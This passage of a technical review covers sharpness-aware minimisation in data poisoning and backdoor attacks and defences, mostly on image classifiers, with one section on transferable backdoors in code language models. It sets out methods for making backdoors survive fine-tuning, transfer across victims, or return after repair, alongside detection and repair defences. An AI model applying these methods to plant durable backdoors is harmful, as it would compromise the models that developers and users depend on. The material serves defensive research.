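In another test, the attacker also used the sharpness penalty while planting a BadNets backdoor. At the strongest setting, the backdoor still worked on 76.04% of triggered images, with 91.68% clean accuracy. Flatter training therefore made the backdoor harder to learn but did not prevent it. After repair, the attack succeeded 6.95% of the time, compared with 1.86% for the standard version. Sharpness seems to accompany backdoors often, but they don't seem to require it.

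### A retest with a different baseline

The 2024 paper also retested FT-SAM to compare it with the method it proposes. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM lowered attack success by an average of 94.29 points across 14 attacks, to about 5%, which broadly confirms the original result. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.53 points, about twice as much as Fisher-guided purification did. Karim and colleagues list no radius in their settings for FT-SAM, so part of this loss may come from tuning.

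FT-SAM also worked on full ImageNet, where it cut attack success by 94.80 points and accuracy by 4.24 points, using a clean set of about 38,000 images (3% of the training data). But it also lowered accuracy on networks with no backdoor, which matters to a developer who repairs networks as a precaution. On these networks, accuracy fell from 77.06% to 71.63% on ImageNet and by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

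Attack success can fall because the network assigns triggered images to a wrong class other than the attacker's target, so Karim and colleagues counted how many triggered images received their correct labels. After FT-SAM, that share was between 57% and 86% for 12 attacks, usually a few points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The finding that most weakens the case for FT-SAM is that ordinary fine-tuning also worked well. Across seven attacks, average attack success was 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% after FT-SAM, and both methods lowered accuracy by between 4 and 5 points. Against Blended, ordinary fine-tuning with 500 images left attack success at 4.81% in the retest but 87.98% in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable because the backdoored networks were trained differently and the blended picture was twice as strong in the retest.

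Ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points in the retest on Blended but by only 1.4 in the original experiment, which suggests that it changed the network much more in the retest. One explanation is that fine-tuning may remove a backdoor whenever it moves the weights far enough, with or without SAM. SAM would then help by moving them far enough in settings where ordinary fine-tuning does not, with a modest loss of accuracy.

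### Backdoors that come back

A network with a low attack success rate may still contain the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored networks with five methods, including FT-SAM, and then tried to restore the backdoors. They trained each repaired network for five passes through 1,000 images, most of them clean. They used less than 1% as many triggered images as the original attack, or fewer than 50 if the attacker had poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10.

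Every method that had worked without knowing the trigger quickly lost its protection, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and several types of network. For two of the methods that were strongest at first, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the average recovery in attack success was about 82% and 85% respectively.

After the same retraining on triggered images, the attack success rate stayed low in networks that had never had a backdoor and in networks that the researchers had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. This is evidence that the retraining did not simply plant a new backdoor in the other repaired networks. They must have kept something that made the original backdoor easy to relearn.

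Min and colleagues also built an attack that does not change the repaired network's weights. They trained a small generator to add changes of up to 16/255 to each image, so that the repaired network's output would match that of a retrained copy in which the backdoor worked again. An early version also fooled clean networks, so it was partly an ordinary test-time attack. They therefore penalised changes that also fooled a network repaired with the real trigger.

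Their explanation is that most repairs had not moved the network far enough from its backdoored original in weight space, so a little retraining could return it to the region where the backdoor worked. They found this by examining the straight line between each repaired network's weights and those of its original. FT-SAM's objective does not rule this out, because it includes no triggered images. It keeps the clean loss low in a neighbourhood of the weights, but the loss on triggered images can still change sharply there.

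Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation, which resembles SAM but takes its gradient from a point partway back to the backdoored network. They report that this keeps attack success low after retraining, but unlike FT-SAM, the method needs an approximate reconstruction of the trigger.

The risk is greatest when a developer gives others a repaired network to fine-tune, because a few dozen poisoned images in the new data could restore the backdoor. These tests also used standard attacks, but some attackers now design backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

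## Sharpness-aware minimisation applied to the poisoned data itself

FT-SAM runs SAM only on clean images. A developer could instead replace the usual optimiser with SAM from the start, with the poisoned images still in the training set. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that this makes some neurons respond more strongly to the trigger. They propose SAM only for training a first network, in which the poisoned images are easier to find. The developer can then remove those images and train the network that will be deployed.

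### How strongly neurons respond to a trigger

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much a trigger changes the output of one neuron. For neuron k it is

TACₖ = average over clean images x of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x̃)‖

where fₖ is the neuron's output and x̃ is the same image with the trigger added. If a neuron outputs 0.2 for a photograph of a dog and 3.2 for the same photograph with the trigger, that photograph contributes 3.0 to the average. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot calculate TAC, but researchers can use it to study a backdoor.

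Many filters train a network on the suspect data and look for images with unusual features, but they are poor at detecting weak backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average AUC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7 when the poisoning rate was lower or the trigger was fainter. AUC is the probability that a filter ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across several attacks, filters and poisoning rates, AUC rose with the average of the two highest TAC values (correlation 0.71). The poisoning rate could affect both, so this correlation alone does not show that raising TAC would improve detection.

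Using SAM to train a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images raised TAC in the neurons where it was already high and sometimes lowered it in the others. The weights of the high-TAC neurons also grew, whereas FT-SAM shrinks them.

### What one SAM update does to a neuron

Zhang and colleagues support this finding with a proposition about a small network that has one hidden layer, one output f and two classes. The attacker's class is 0, which the network chooses when f is low. On a poisoned image x̃, hidden neuron j has the activation hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x̃) and adds aⱼhⱼ to f, so a neuron with a negative aⱼ favours the attacker's class. If the neuron is active, a SAM update raises wⱼ·x̃ by more than an SGD update does when

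aⱼ < − hⱼ / ((1 − p) ‖∇f‖²)

Here p is the probability that the network still gives the other class, and ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to all the weights.

The condition reflects two opposing effects of SAM's climb. The climb makes the network less confident in the attacker's class, which raises p and makes the update larger. It also moves aⱼ towards zero, which makes the update to this neuron smaller. The first effect is stronger when aⱼ is sufficiently negative.

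For example, if p = 0.1, hⱼ = 1 and ‖∇f‖² = 10, the threshold is −0.11. A climb with a radius of 0.1 raises p to about 0.13. A neuron with aⱼ = −0.5 then gets an update 24% larger than under SGD, while one with aⱼ = −0.1 gets an update about 10% smaller. This resembles the pattern in the ResNet-18, where SAM strengthened the neurons that already responded most.

The algebra does not involve the trigger, however. It would apply equally to a clean image with label 0, so it shows only that SAM strengthens neurons that already contribute heavily to an image's label. Treating these as backdoor neurons is a further assumption. The proposition is also limited to a single update on a single image.

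A stronger response does not necessarily raise the attack success rate. Suppose the true class of an image scores 5 points more than the attacker's class. If the trigger adds 8 points to the attacker's class, the attack already succeeds, and increasing the 8 to 12 changes nothing. But if the trigger adds only 4 points, increasing this to 6 turns a failure into a success. SAM could therefore make weak backdoors succeed more often while leaving strong ones unchanged. The main results do not compare attack success after SAM and after SGD, so they do not show whether this happens, but nothing in them suggests that SAM would remove a backdoor.

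### Finding the poisoned images

The detection method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data using SAM with a radius of 0.1.
2. Extract each image's features g and rescale them to Σ^(−1/2)Pg. The matrix P keeps the main directions in which the features vary, and Σ is the covariance of the features of clean images.
3. Give the rescaled features to an existing filter.

The second step is needed because SAM also increases the variation among clean images of the same class. Rescaling shrinks the directions in which clean images vary most, so ordinary variation looks less suspicious. The developer needs some trusted images to estimate Σ. Zhang and colleagues used 250 per class, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, as many as FT-SAM needed in its main experiment.

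They tested five filters against ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned. Two of the filters were activation clustering and spectral signatures. The other three, Spectre, SCAn and Beatrix, apply different statistical tests to the features. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images a filter finds, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it wrongly flags. The table gives averages over the ten attacks, in percent.

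| Filter | True positives | True positives with SAM | False positives | False positives with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | 42.3 | 72.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| SCAn | 84.2 | 87.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 58.9 | 83.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Activation clustering | 67.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Beatrix | 13.6 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The average gain in true positives is 34.38 points (34.3 in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version). Half of this gain comes from Beatrix. Without SAM, Beatrix hardly worked, and against five of the ten attacks it flagged poisoned images no more often than clean ones. The other four filters gained 21.6 points on average.

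SAM improved activation clustering against only a few attacks. The filter went from finding almost none of the poisoned images to finding at least 97% of them for Blended, one clean-label attack and Adap-Blend, which is designed to give poisoned images features similar to those of clean ones. Over the other seven attacks, the average did not change. SAM made the filter much worse against BadNets, where the share of poisoned images it found fell from 96.8% to 95.4% and the number of clean images it wrongly flagged rose from about 50 to about 6,300.

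SAM contributes more than the rescaling. Spectral signatures found 32.9% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack without either, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with SAM alone and 94.6% with both. In a second set of tests, Beatrix gained 53.8 points and activation clustering 34.1, although the paper is inconsistent about whether these tests used Tiny ImageNet or the German traffic signs. SAM also helped at lower poisoning rates, but with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the filters found fewer than 60% of the poisoned images on average.

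The main results do not include the clean accuracy or attack success rate of a network retrained on the remaining images. Other work on removing poisoned images, such as *FLARE* (2024), reports both. Even a high detection rate can leave enough poisoned images for an attack to succeed. A filter that finds 95% of 2,500 poisoned images misses 125, and Zhang and colleagues' own attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time on average with only 50. False positives can also concentrate in one class. Against Adap-Blend, SCAn wrongly flagged 10.5% of the clean images with or without SAM, which is about 5,000 images, the size of a CIFAR-10 class. If they all belonged to the attacker's class, a retrained network would have almost no examples of it.

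Methods other than SAM can also exaggerate the difference between poisoned and clean images. Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting*, make a backdoored network forget the clean majority while it continues to learn from suspicious images. They report an average true positive rate of 99.28% and a false positive rate of 0.06% on four standard attacks. These figures are better than any in the table, but they cover fewer attacks.

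### Why SAM resists wrong labels but not triggers

SAM's effect on backdoors seems to conflict with the claim by Foret and colleagues that SAM is robust to label noise. Newer experiments support that claim. Luong, Nguyen-Quang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, SAM and their own variant, SANER, on data with wrong labels in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels Through Gradient Down-weighting*. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images. In the noisy CIFAR-100 rows, 25% or 50% of the labels are wrong at random. Mini-WebVision consists of web images with naturally occurring label errors.

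| Data and network | SGD | SAM | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no noise, ResNet-18 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% noise, ResNet-34 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% noise, ResNet-34 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% noise, WideResNet-28-10 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| Mini-WebVision, ResNet-18 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 70.8 |

SAM's accuracy is 2 or 3 points higher than SGD's when some labels are wrong, and about 1 point higher when all are correct. These gains compare the best accuracy each method reached at any time during training. A network that goes on to memorise wrong labels may finish with lower accuracy, so the table could understate SAM's advantage at the end of training.

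Luong and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier and two images of the same class, one labelled correctly and the other wrongly. Both images share a feature, such as the shape of a dog's ear, but training on them moves the feature's weight in opposite directions. Once the classifier has learned the class, it fits the correct image well and the wrong label badly, so the mislabelled image moves the weight more.

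If the classifier gives both images an 88.1% probability of belonging to their true class, the correctly labelled image pulls with a strength of 0.119 and the mislabelled one with 0.881, a net pull of 0.762 towards the wrong label. SAM first adjusts the weights so that each image fits its own label less well, then calculates the gradient. If this adjustment changes each score by 1, the pulls become 0.269 and 0.953, and the net pull falls by 10% to 0.684. The mislabelled image's pull was already close to its maximum of 1, so SAM mainly strengthens the pull of the correctly labelled image.

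The same effect appears in deep networks. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, SAM made 35% to 45% of the individual gradient values smaller than they were under SGD. The reduced part of the gradient pointed in a similar direction to the gradient from the mislabelled images, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7. When Luong and colleagues restored these values to their SGD size and left the rest of SAM unchanged, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under SAM. SANER reduces the same values further, which explains its higher accuracy.

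Unlike the dog's ear in this example, a backdoor trigger appears only in poisoned images, so no correctly labelled image pulls the trigger's weight in the opposite direction. If the mislabelled image contains the trigger, SAM increases the pull on the trigger's weight by 8%, from 0.881 to 0.953. SANER would not reduce this value, since it acts only on values that SAM has made smaller. SAM can therefore slow the learning of "this dog is a frog" and speed up the learning of "this trigger means frog". Luong and colleagues did not test triggers, so this is an inference from their model.

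A randomly mislabelled image also has details that no other image shares, and a network can use them to memorise the wrong label. The linear example does not explain why SAM would resist this, but an earlier theorem by Chen and colleagues, summarised in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025), does for a small convolutional network. The theorem assumes that each image contains a signal shared by its class and its own random noise. SAM's climb can switch off the neurons that would respond to the noise, so the network memorises less of it while still learning the signal. A trigger that appears in thousands of images with the same label resembles the signal more than the noise. Tang and Khanna also prove that SAM loses this resistance on data that the network is being trained to forget, so the effect depends on the training objective.

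Some evidence suggests that consistent label errors reduce SAM's accuracy more than random ones do. With 50% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong at random, a ResNet-18 trained with SAM reached 61.2% accuracy, and SANER added 5.2 points. When the errors followed a fixed pattern from one class to another, SAM reached only 39.1%, and SANER added 0.9 points. At 25% noise, however, SAM did slightly better with the fixed pattern. A 50% rate of fixed-pattern errors is also an extreme case, because the wrong label can be as common as the right one.

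### Direct tests on other poisons

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to leave clean accuracy roughly normal but make the trained network unusually easy to fool at test time. The attack changes every training image by up to 3/255. It keeps the loss low on both the original and the altered images but increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels, so a small change to a test image can raise the loss sharply.

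He and colleagues trained three networks on a poisoned CIFAR-10 with SAM, AT and their own defence, which penalises curvature with respect to the pixels. The first number in each cell is clean accuracy in percent. The second is the average size of the smallest PGD perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, as a percentage of the image's size, so a higher number means a more robust network.

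| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 89 / 0.94 | 81 / 1.01 | 78 / 1.48 |
| Ordinary, poisoned data | 75 / 0.50 | 76 / 0.57 | 74 / 0.62 |
| SAM, poisoned data | 76 / 0.50 | 79 / 0.57 | 78 / 0.57 |
| AT, poisoned data | 78 / 0.77 | 79 / 0.78 | 78 / 0.86 |
| Pixel-curvature penalty, poisoned data | 80 / 1.25 | 71 / 1.31 | 68 / 1.54 |

SAM raised clean accuracy by 1 to 4 points but restored none of the lost robustness. He and colleagues suggest that this is because SAM reduces curvature with respect to the weights, while their attack increases it with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training improved robustness more than SAM did and was no less accurate, though it still left VGG-16 well below its accuracy on clean data. The evidence is limited because the ResNet-18 was poorly trained, reaching only 81% on clean CIFAR-10. The attack is also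 easier to notice than intended, since it lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 14 points.

No published test seems to have used SAM to train on unlearnable examples. The closest evidence is from *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), which measured sharpness in networks trained with SGD. They changed the weights of one layer at a time by up to 0.05 and recorded the largest change in the training loss. They counted the sets of weights for which this change exceeded a threshold based on clean training. On CIFAR-10, the count for Huang and colleagues' noise was 19% of the count for clean data, and the counts for four other poisons were between 16% and 46% of it.

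That the solutions are already this flat suggests SAM may not work well as a defence. One would also expect low sharpness from noise that brings the training loss close to zero. Fowl and colleagues' poison was an exception, with a count 64% higher than for clean data. On 100 classes of ImageNet, five of the six poisons gave higher counts than clean data, and Huang and colleagues' noise gave a lower one. SAM might therefore affect some availability attacks more than others, but Ye and colleagues did not include it among the defences they tested.

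None of the targeted poisoning studies described earlier trained the victim with SAM either. SAM might disrupt gradient matching a little, because the attacker aligns gradients at one setting of the weights and SAM calculates them at another. A convincing test would also need an adaptive attack, with poisons made using SAM's gradients.

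## Poisoning attacks that use flatness

A poison made with a substitute network may fail if the victim starts from different random weights or uses another optimiser or type of network. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with SAPA, a method that uses SAM's weight perturbation to choose poisoned data so that the attack still works after the network's weights change slightly. Other attackers have used SAM to make backdoors harder to remove.

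### A poison that works for nearby weights

Let Q be a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. If the attacker wants an aeroplane classified as a frog, Q is the loss on the aeroplane with the label "frog". SAPA looks for poisoned data D that solve

min over D of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Q(w* + v) ]

where w* is the set of weights that training on D produces. SAM has the same min-max form, but it adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, whereas SAPA adjusts the data to lower the attacker's loss.

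Suppose one poison gives Q = 0.1 at the trained weights but 3 at the worst point nearby, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. An ordinary attack would use the first, which makes the network 90% confident that the aeroplane is a frog, but this could drop to 5% if the victim's weights came out slightly differently. SAPA would use the second, which gives 67% confidence at the trained weights and at least 55% throughout the neighbourhood.

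He and colleagues would ideally optimise the poison against the most resistant of all the networks that fit the poisoned data well. They cannot search that whole set, so they search within a radius of 0.05 around one network. A change of that size, spread evenly over a ResNet-18's weights, would alter each weight by about 0.000015. Networks trained from different random starts are much further apart, so the neighbourhood will not contain the victim's network. SAPA probably helps indirectly, by avoiding poisons that depend on fine details of one network. Using SAPA with eight networks instead of one raised the success rate of a targeted attack from 80.0% to 87.1%, but took ten times as long.

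The researchers added SAPA to three existing attacks. The targeted attack was gradient matching, and the backdoor attack was Sleeper Agent, a version of gradient matching that makes only faint changes to the training images. Both altered 1% of the data. The availability attack altered every image with noise developed by Huang and colleagues. The victims trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The results are percentages.

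| Attack and measure | Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with SAPA | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, attack success | 16/255 | 72.9 | 80.1 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| Targeted, attack success | 8/255 | 35.4 | 48.4 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| Targeted, attack success | 4/255 | 10.3 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 31.6 |
| Backdoor, attack success | 16/255 | 90.9 | 98.1 | 58.3 | 72.4 |
| Backdoor, attack success | 8/255 | 31.5 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 41.8 |
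| Availability, clean accuracy | 8/255 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |

SAPA strengthened the attack in every row, with the largest gains at the smaller budgets. Some individual gains are uncertain. For example, the 7-point gain for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Clean data still counter the availability attack effectively. When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was unaltered, clean accuracy was 83.7% with SAPA and 87.1% without it.

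The evidence that SAPA carries over to other types of network is less consistent. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor on a VGG-11, SAPA raised attack success from 85.8% to 94.3% according to one table, but from 31.9% to 37.4% according to another, at the same budget and poisoning rate.

SAPA also strengthened the poison of Fowl and colleagues, lowering clean accuracy from 11.9% to 9.6%. The worst-case explanation doesn't apply here, because the formula moves the weights to raise the same loss that the noise raises. The weight perturbation therefore helps the attacker instead of opposing them.

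### Victims who train with SAM or AT

To test their attack, He and colleagues tried SAM on unlearnable examples and targeted poisons, which studies of SAM as a defence had not done. They also tried Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. The availability columns give clean accuracy and the other columns give attack success, all in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Victim's training | Availability | With SAPA | Targeted | With SAPA | Backdoor | With SAPA |
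|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 21.2 | 10.9 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| SAM | 28.9 | 11.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | 40.8 | 36.7 | 58.4 | 65.5 | 69.7 | 76.5 |

SAM was a weak defence even against the original attacks. It recovered 8 points of accuracy against Huang and colleagues' noise, which is an availability attack, and cut the backdoor's success by 12 points, but it did nothing against targeted poisoning. When the attacks used SAPA, SAM recovered almost no accuracy against the availability attack but still cut the backdoor's success by 12 points. Mixup, which uses much less computation than SAM, did better in every case.

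Adversarial training (AT) worked far better, though the researchers tested it only on availability attacks. It raised accuracy from 21.2% to 82.0% against Huang and colleagues' noise and from 10.9% to 73.2% against SAPA. The SAPA result is still about 12 points below AT on clean data, a drop similar to the one MI-UE causes at a matched budget. The researchers report only one AT setting, so it is unclear whether a different budget would recover more accuracy.

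### Attacks on code models

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from images to language models that name or summarise pieces of Python code. The trigger is a set of renamed variables, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The attacker chooses the names using a substitute model trained with SAM, hoping they will also work on a victim's model trained on different code.

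The attack succeeded 73.2% of the time on average after a defence that removes unnatural-looking code. SAM accounts for only a small part of this success. When Chang and colleagues trained the substitute model without SAM, success before the defence fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the task and the victim's data. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same principle to recommender systems.

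### Backdoors that stay after fine-tuning

An attacker who trains the network has more options than one who only supplies data. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who downloads a trained network or pays someone else to train it, then fine-tunes it on a small clean dataset. The attacker first uses SAM to train on a mixture of clean and triggered images, so that the backdoored network lies in a flat region. The attacker then trains gently on clean images alone, which leaves little error for the developer's fine-tuning to correct.

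Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance d raises the loss by at most about

½ λ d²

where λ is the largest curvature. If λ is 100 and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.3, the loss can rise by 4.5, enough to destroy a backdoor. If λ is 2 and the distance is 0.1, it can rise by only 0.01. SAM is meant to reduce λ, and the second stage is meant to reduce d.

Pham and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and made 5% of the dataset available for the repair. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first for a conventionally trained backdoor and then for one trained with their method.

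| Trigger | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | 99.6 / 100 | 1.8 / 100 | 1.2 / 100 | 2.5 / 100 |
| Blended picture | 100 / 100 | 8.5 / 100 | 22.3 / 100 | 33.1 / 100 |
| Faint waves | 99.9 / 99.4 | 0.4 / 98.0 | 0.6 / 97.6 | 0.5 / 99.3 |
| Pattern that varies by image | 100 / 100 | 6.9 / 99.9 | 5.5 / 99.9 | 13.8 / 99.9 |

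None of the repairs had any real effect on the new backdoors. Clean accuracy stayed between 91.2% and 91.8% after repair, slightly higher than for the conventional backdoors, so a developer checking it would see no sign of a problem. The coloured-square backdoor also survived 200 passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

The results were similar on German traffic signs but weaker on ten ImageNet classes, where attack success after repair was between 47% and 88%. The comparison with conventional backdoors is less informative on ImageNet because the repairs badly damaged the networks with those backdoors. For example, FT-SAM lowered the clean accuracy of the network with the coloured square from 89.7% to 37.1%.

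Pham and colleagues left out SAM and the second stage, each in turn, to separate their effects. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for the coloured square on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| SAM only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Second stage only | 40.5 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

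A backdoor trained with SAM alone survives FT-SAM but neither of the other repairs, so a flat region is not enough to make a backdoor permanent. Pham and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's usual success to the fact that it shrinks large weights. This would explain the second row only if SAM left the backdoor's weights smaller, but the study of SAM for detecting poisoned images found that SAM enlarges them. FT-SAM may instead fail because the attacker has already flattened the loss, so its climb barely raises the loss and the repair has little gradient to follow.

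FT-SAM may also have failed because its radius was too small. Pham and colleagues set it to 0.05, whereas FT-SAM's inventors used 2 on CIFAR-10, or 0.5 in their version without scaling. With the smaller radius, even the conventional blended backdoor still worked on 33.1% of images, compared with 4.9% in the original FT-SAM experiments.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate might also help. When Pham and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold in a simple version of the attacker's own second stage, attack success fell to 7.1%, and clean accuracy was 89.8%. The network had started that stage in the region SAM had found, so fine-tuning can move a network out of such a region if it changes the weights enough.

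### Three kinds of flatness

A network can be flat for one set of data and sharp for another, and three losses matter here. The clean loss measures errors on unmodified images. The poisoned loss measures errors on the training data, including whatever the attacker has put there. The attacker's loss, Q, measures how far the network is from doing what the attacker wants. If the attacker adds the trigger to a share r of the images and relabels them, then approximately

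poisoned loss = (1 − r) × clean loss + r × Q

The curvatures combine in the same way. In a direction where the clean loss has a curvature of 1 and Q has a curvature of 50, the poisoned loss has a curvature of 5.9 when r = 0.1.

In a model with two weights, a and b, let the clean loss be ½a² and let Q be ½hb². The backdoor works perfectly at b = 0. Clean images provide no gradient for b, so fine-tuning can change it only incidentally, for example through a penalty on large weights. Suppose b moves by 0.5. If h = 40, Q rises to 5 and the probability of the attacker's class falls to 0.7%. If h = 1, Q rises to 0.125 and the probability is still 88%. The clean loss is equally flat in both cases, so measuring its flatness would not distinguish the fragile backdoor from the durable one.

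The defences and attacks change different losses:

| Method | Loss that it flattens | Consequence for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | Clean loss | May remove a backdoor as a side effect |
| SAM on poisoned data | Poisoned loss, which includes Q for a relabelled backdoor | Can make a backdoor more durable |
| SAPA for targeted poisoning and backdoors | Q, through the choice of data | Makes the attack less sensitive to how the victim trains |
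| Pham and colleagues' first stage | Poisoned loss, including Q | Helps the backdoor to survive fine-tuning |

A developer who plans to repair a network would therefore prefer Q to be sharp before the repair, so that small changes to the weights break the backdoor. After the repair, Q should be high at the new weights and throughout the region around them. Q evidently did not stay high throughout that region in the repaired networks where Min and colleagues restored backdoors.

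A flat loss can also be high. In an availability attack, the attacker wants a high clean loss, and a network that gives every class the same probability for every image can have a perfectly flat clean loss while its accuracy is no better than guessing.

An attacker can train or choose data to reduce the high curvature that Karim and colleagues reported in backdoored networks, so it is not a reliable warning sign. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) includes a SAPA backdoor among the harder test cases for a check based on sharpness. A developer can measure the sharpness of the clean loss and the poisoned loss directly, but needs the trigger or the target image to measure the sharpness of Q. For a backdoor, the closest substitute is a reconstructed trigger, and its usefulness depends on how well it matches the real one.

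## Comparing the defences on a few small image datasets

Nearly every defence described so far has a result on CIFAR-10, and the table below lists ten of them. Sharing a dataset may not be enough to show which defence is best. The last two columns give percentages without the defence, then with it. A dash marks a measure that does not apply or that the main results leave out.

| Defence and study | Attack | Data poisoned | What the defender needs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
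|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, Fowl and colleagues | Availability | 100% | A limit on the noise | 7.3 → 83.0 | – |
| AT, Zhu, Miao and colleagues | Availability (MI-UE) | 100% | A limit on the noise | 10.0 → 70.6 | – |
| SAM, He, Xu and colleagues | Availability | 100% | Nothing extra | 21.2 → 28.9 | – |
| SAM, He, Xu and colleagues | Targeted | 1% | Nothing extra | – | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Poison immunity, Geiping and colleagues | Targeted | 1% | An attack to simulate | 92.0 → 88.6 | 100 → 10 |
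| AT, Weng and colleagues | Backdoor (clean-label sticker) | 5% | A limit on the noise | 90.0 → 79.3 | 64.1 → 99.9 |
| Spatial AT, Gao and colleagues | Backdoor (checkerboard) | 0.5% | Some idea of the trigger | 94.8 → 84.2 | 100 → 3.0 |
| FT-SAM, Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Ten backdoors | 10% | 2,500 clean images | 91.2 → 92.1 | 95.7 → 2.5 |
| FT-SAM, Pham and colleagues | Backdoor trained to survive repair | 10% | 2,500 clean images | 91.2–91.8 after repair | 100 → 100 |
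| SAM with a filter, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Ten backdoors | 5% | 2,500 clean images | – | – |

### Why the rows do not form a ranking

The two FT-SAM rows give opposite results because the attackers differ. Pham and colleagues' attacker trained the network and prepared it to survive a repair, whereas the ten standard backdoors were not designed to survive one. Pham and colleagues also used a much smaller radius in their version of FT-SAM.

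The measured change in clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with ordinary training on the same poisoned data, AT appears to gain 76 points against Fowl and colleagues' availability attack and to lose 11 against Weng and colleagues' sticker, because the availability attack ruins the undefended network's accuracy and the sticker leaves it intact. Compared with ordinary training on clean data, AT ends up 11 or 12 points lower in both cases.

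The defender's clean images are also useful by themselves. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) adapted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with only 2,500 clean images. It reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 59.7% when trained from scratch on the same images. A developer with that many trusted images and a trusted pretrained network could therefore discard the suspect data. Accuracy would be 12 points below that of FT-SAM, but less than 3 points below that of AT on the poison of Fowl and colleagues.

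The methods also act at different times. AT replaces ordinary training, FT-SAM fine-tunes a network that has already been trained, and the SAM-assisted filter selects data for a later training run. Some of these methods can be combined, since a developer could filter the data, train on it, and then repair the network with FT-SAM.

A single score does not solve the problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, use the defence effectiveness rate, which the FT-SAM paper introduced:

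DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions, and a rise in either measure counts as zero. Poison immunity and spatial AT both score 0.93, although spatial AT loses about 11 points of accuracy and poison immunity only about 3. Doing nothing scores 0.5. AT against Weng and colleagues' sticker scores 0.45, which is below 0.5 only because of the lost accuracy, as the rise in attack success from 64.1% to 99.9% counts as zero. Availability attacks have no attack success rate, so they cannot be scored this way.

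### How researchers test backdoor defences

The narrow choice of test data is typical of backdoor research. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Most use three datasets and one to three types of network. CIFAR-10 is by far the most common dataset, and ResNets are the most common networks. Only about a fifth of the papers use ImageNet. The most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

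Abad and colleagues give two versions of their best-known figure. In the introduction, they write that over 73% of defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion they write that 73% are tested only on those two datasets. The first version is more plausible because most papers use three datasets.

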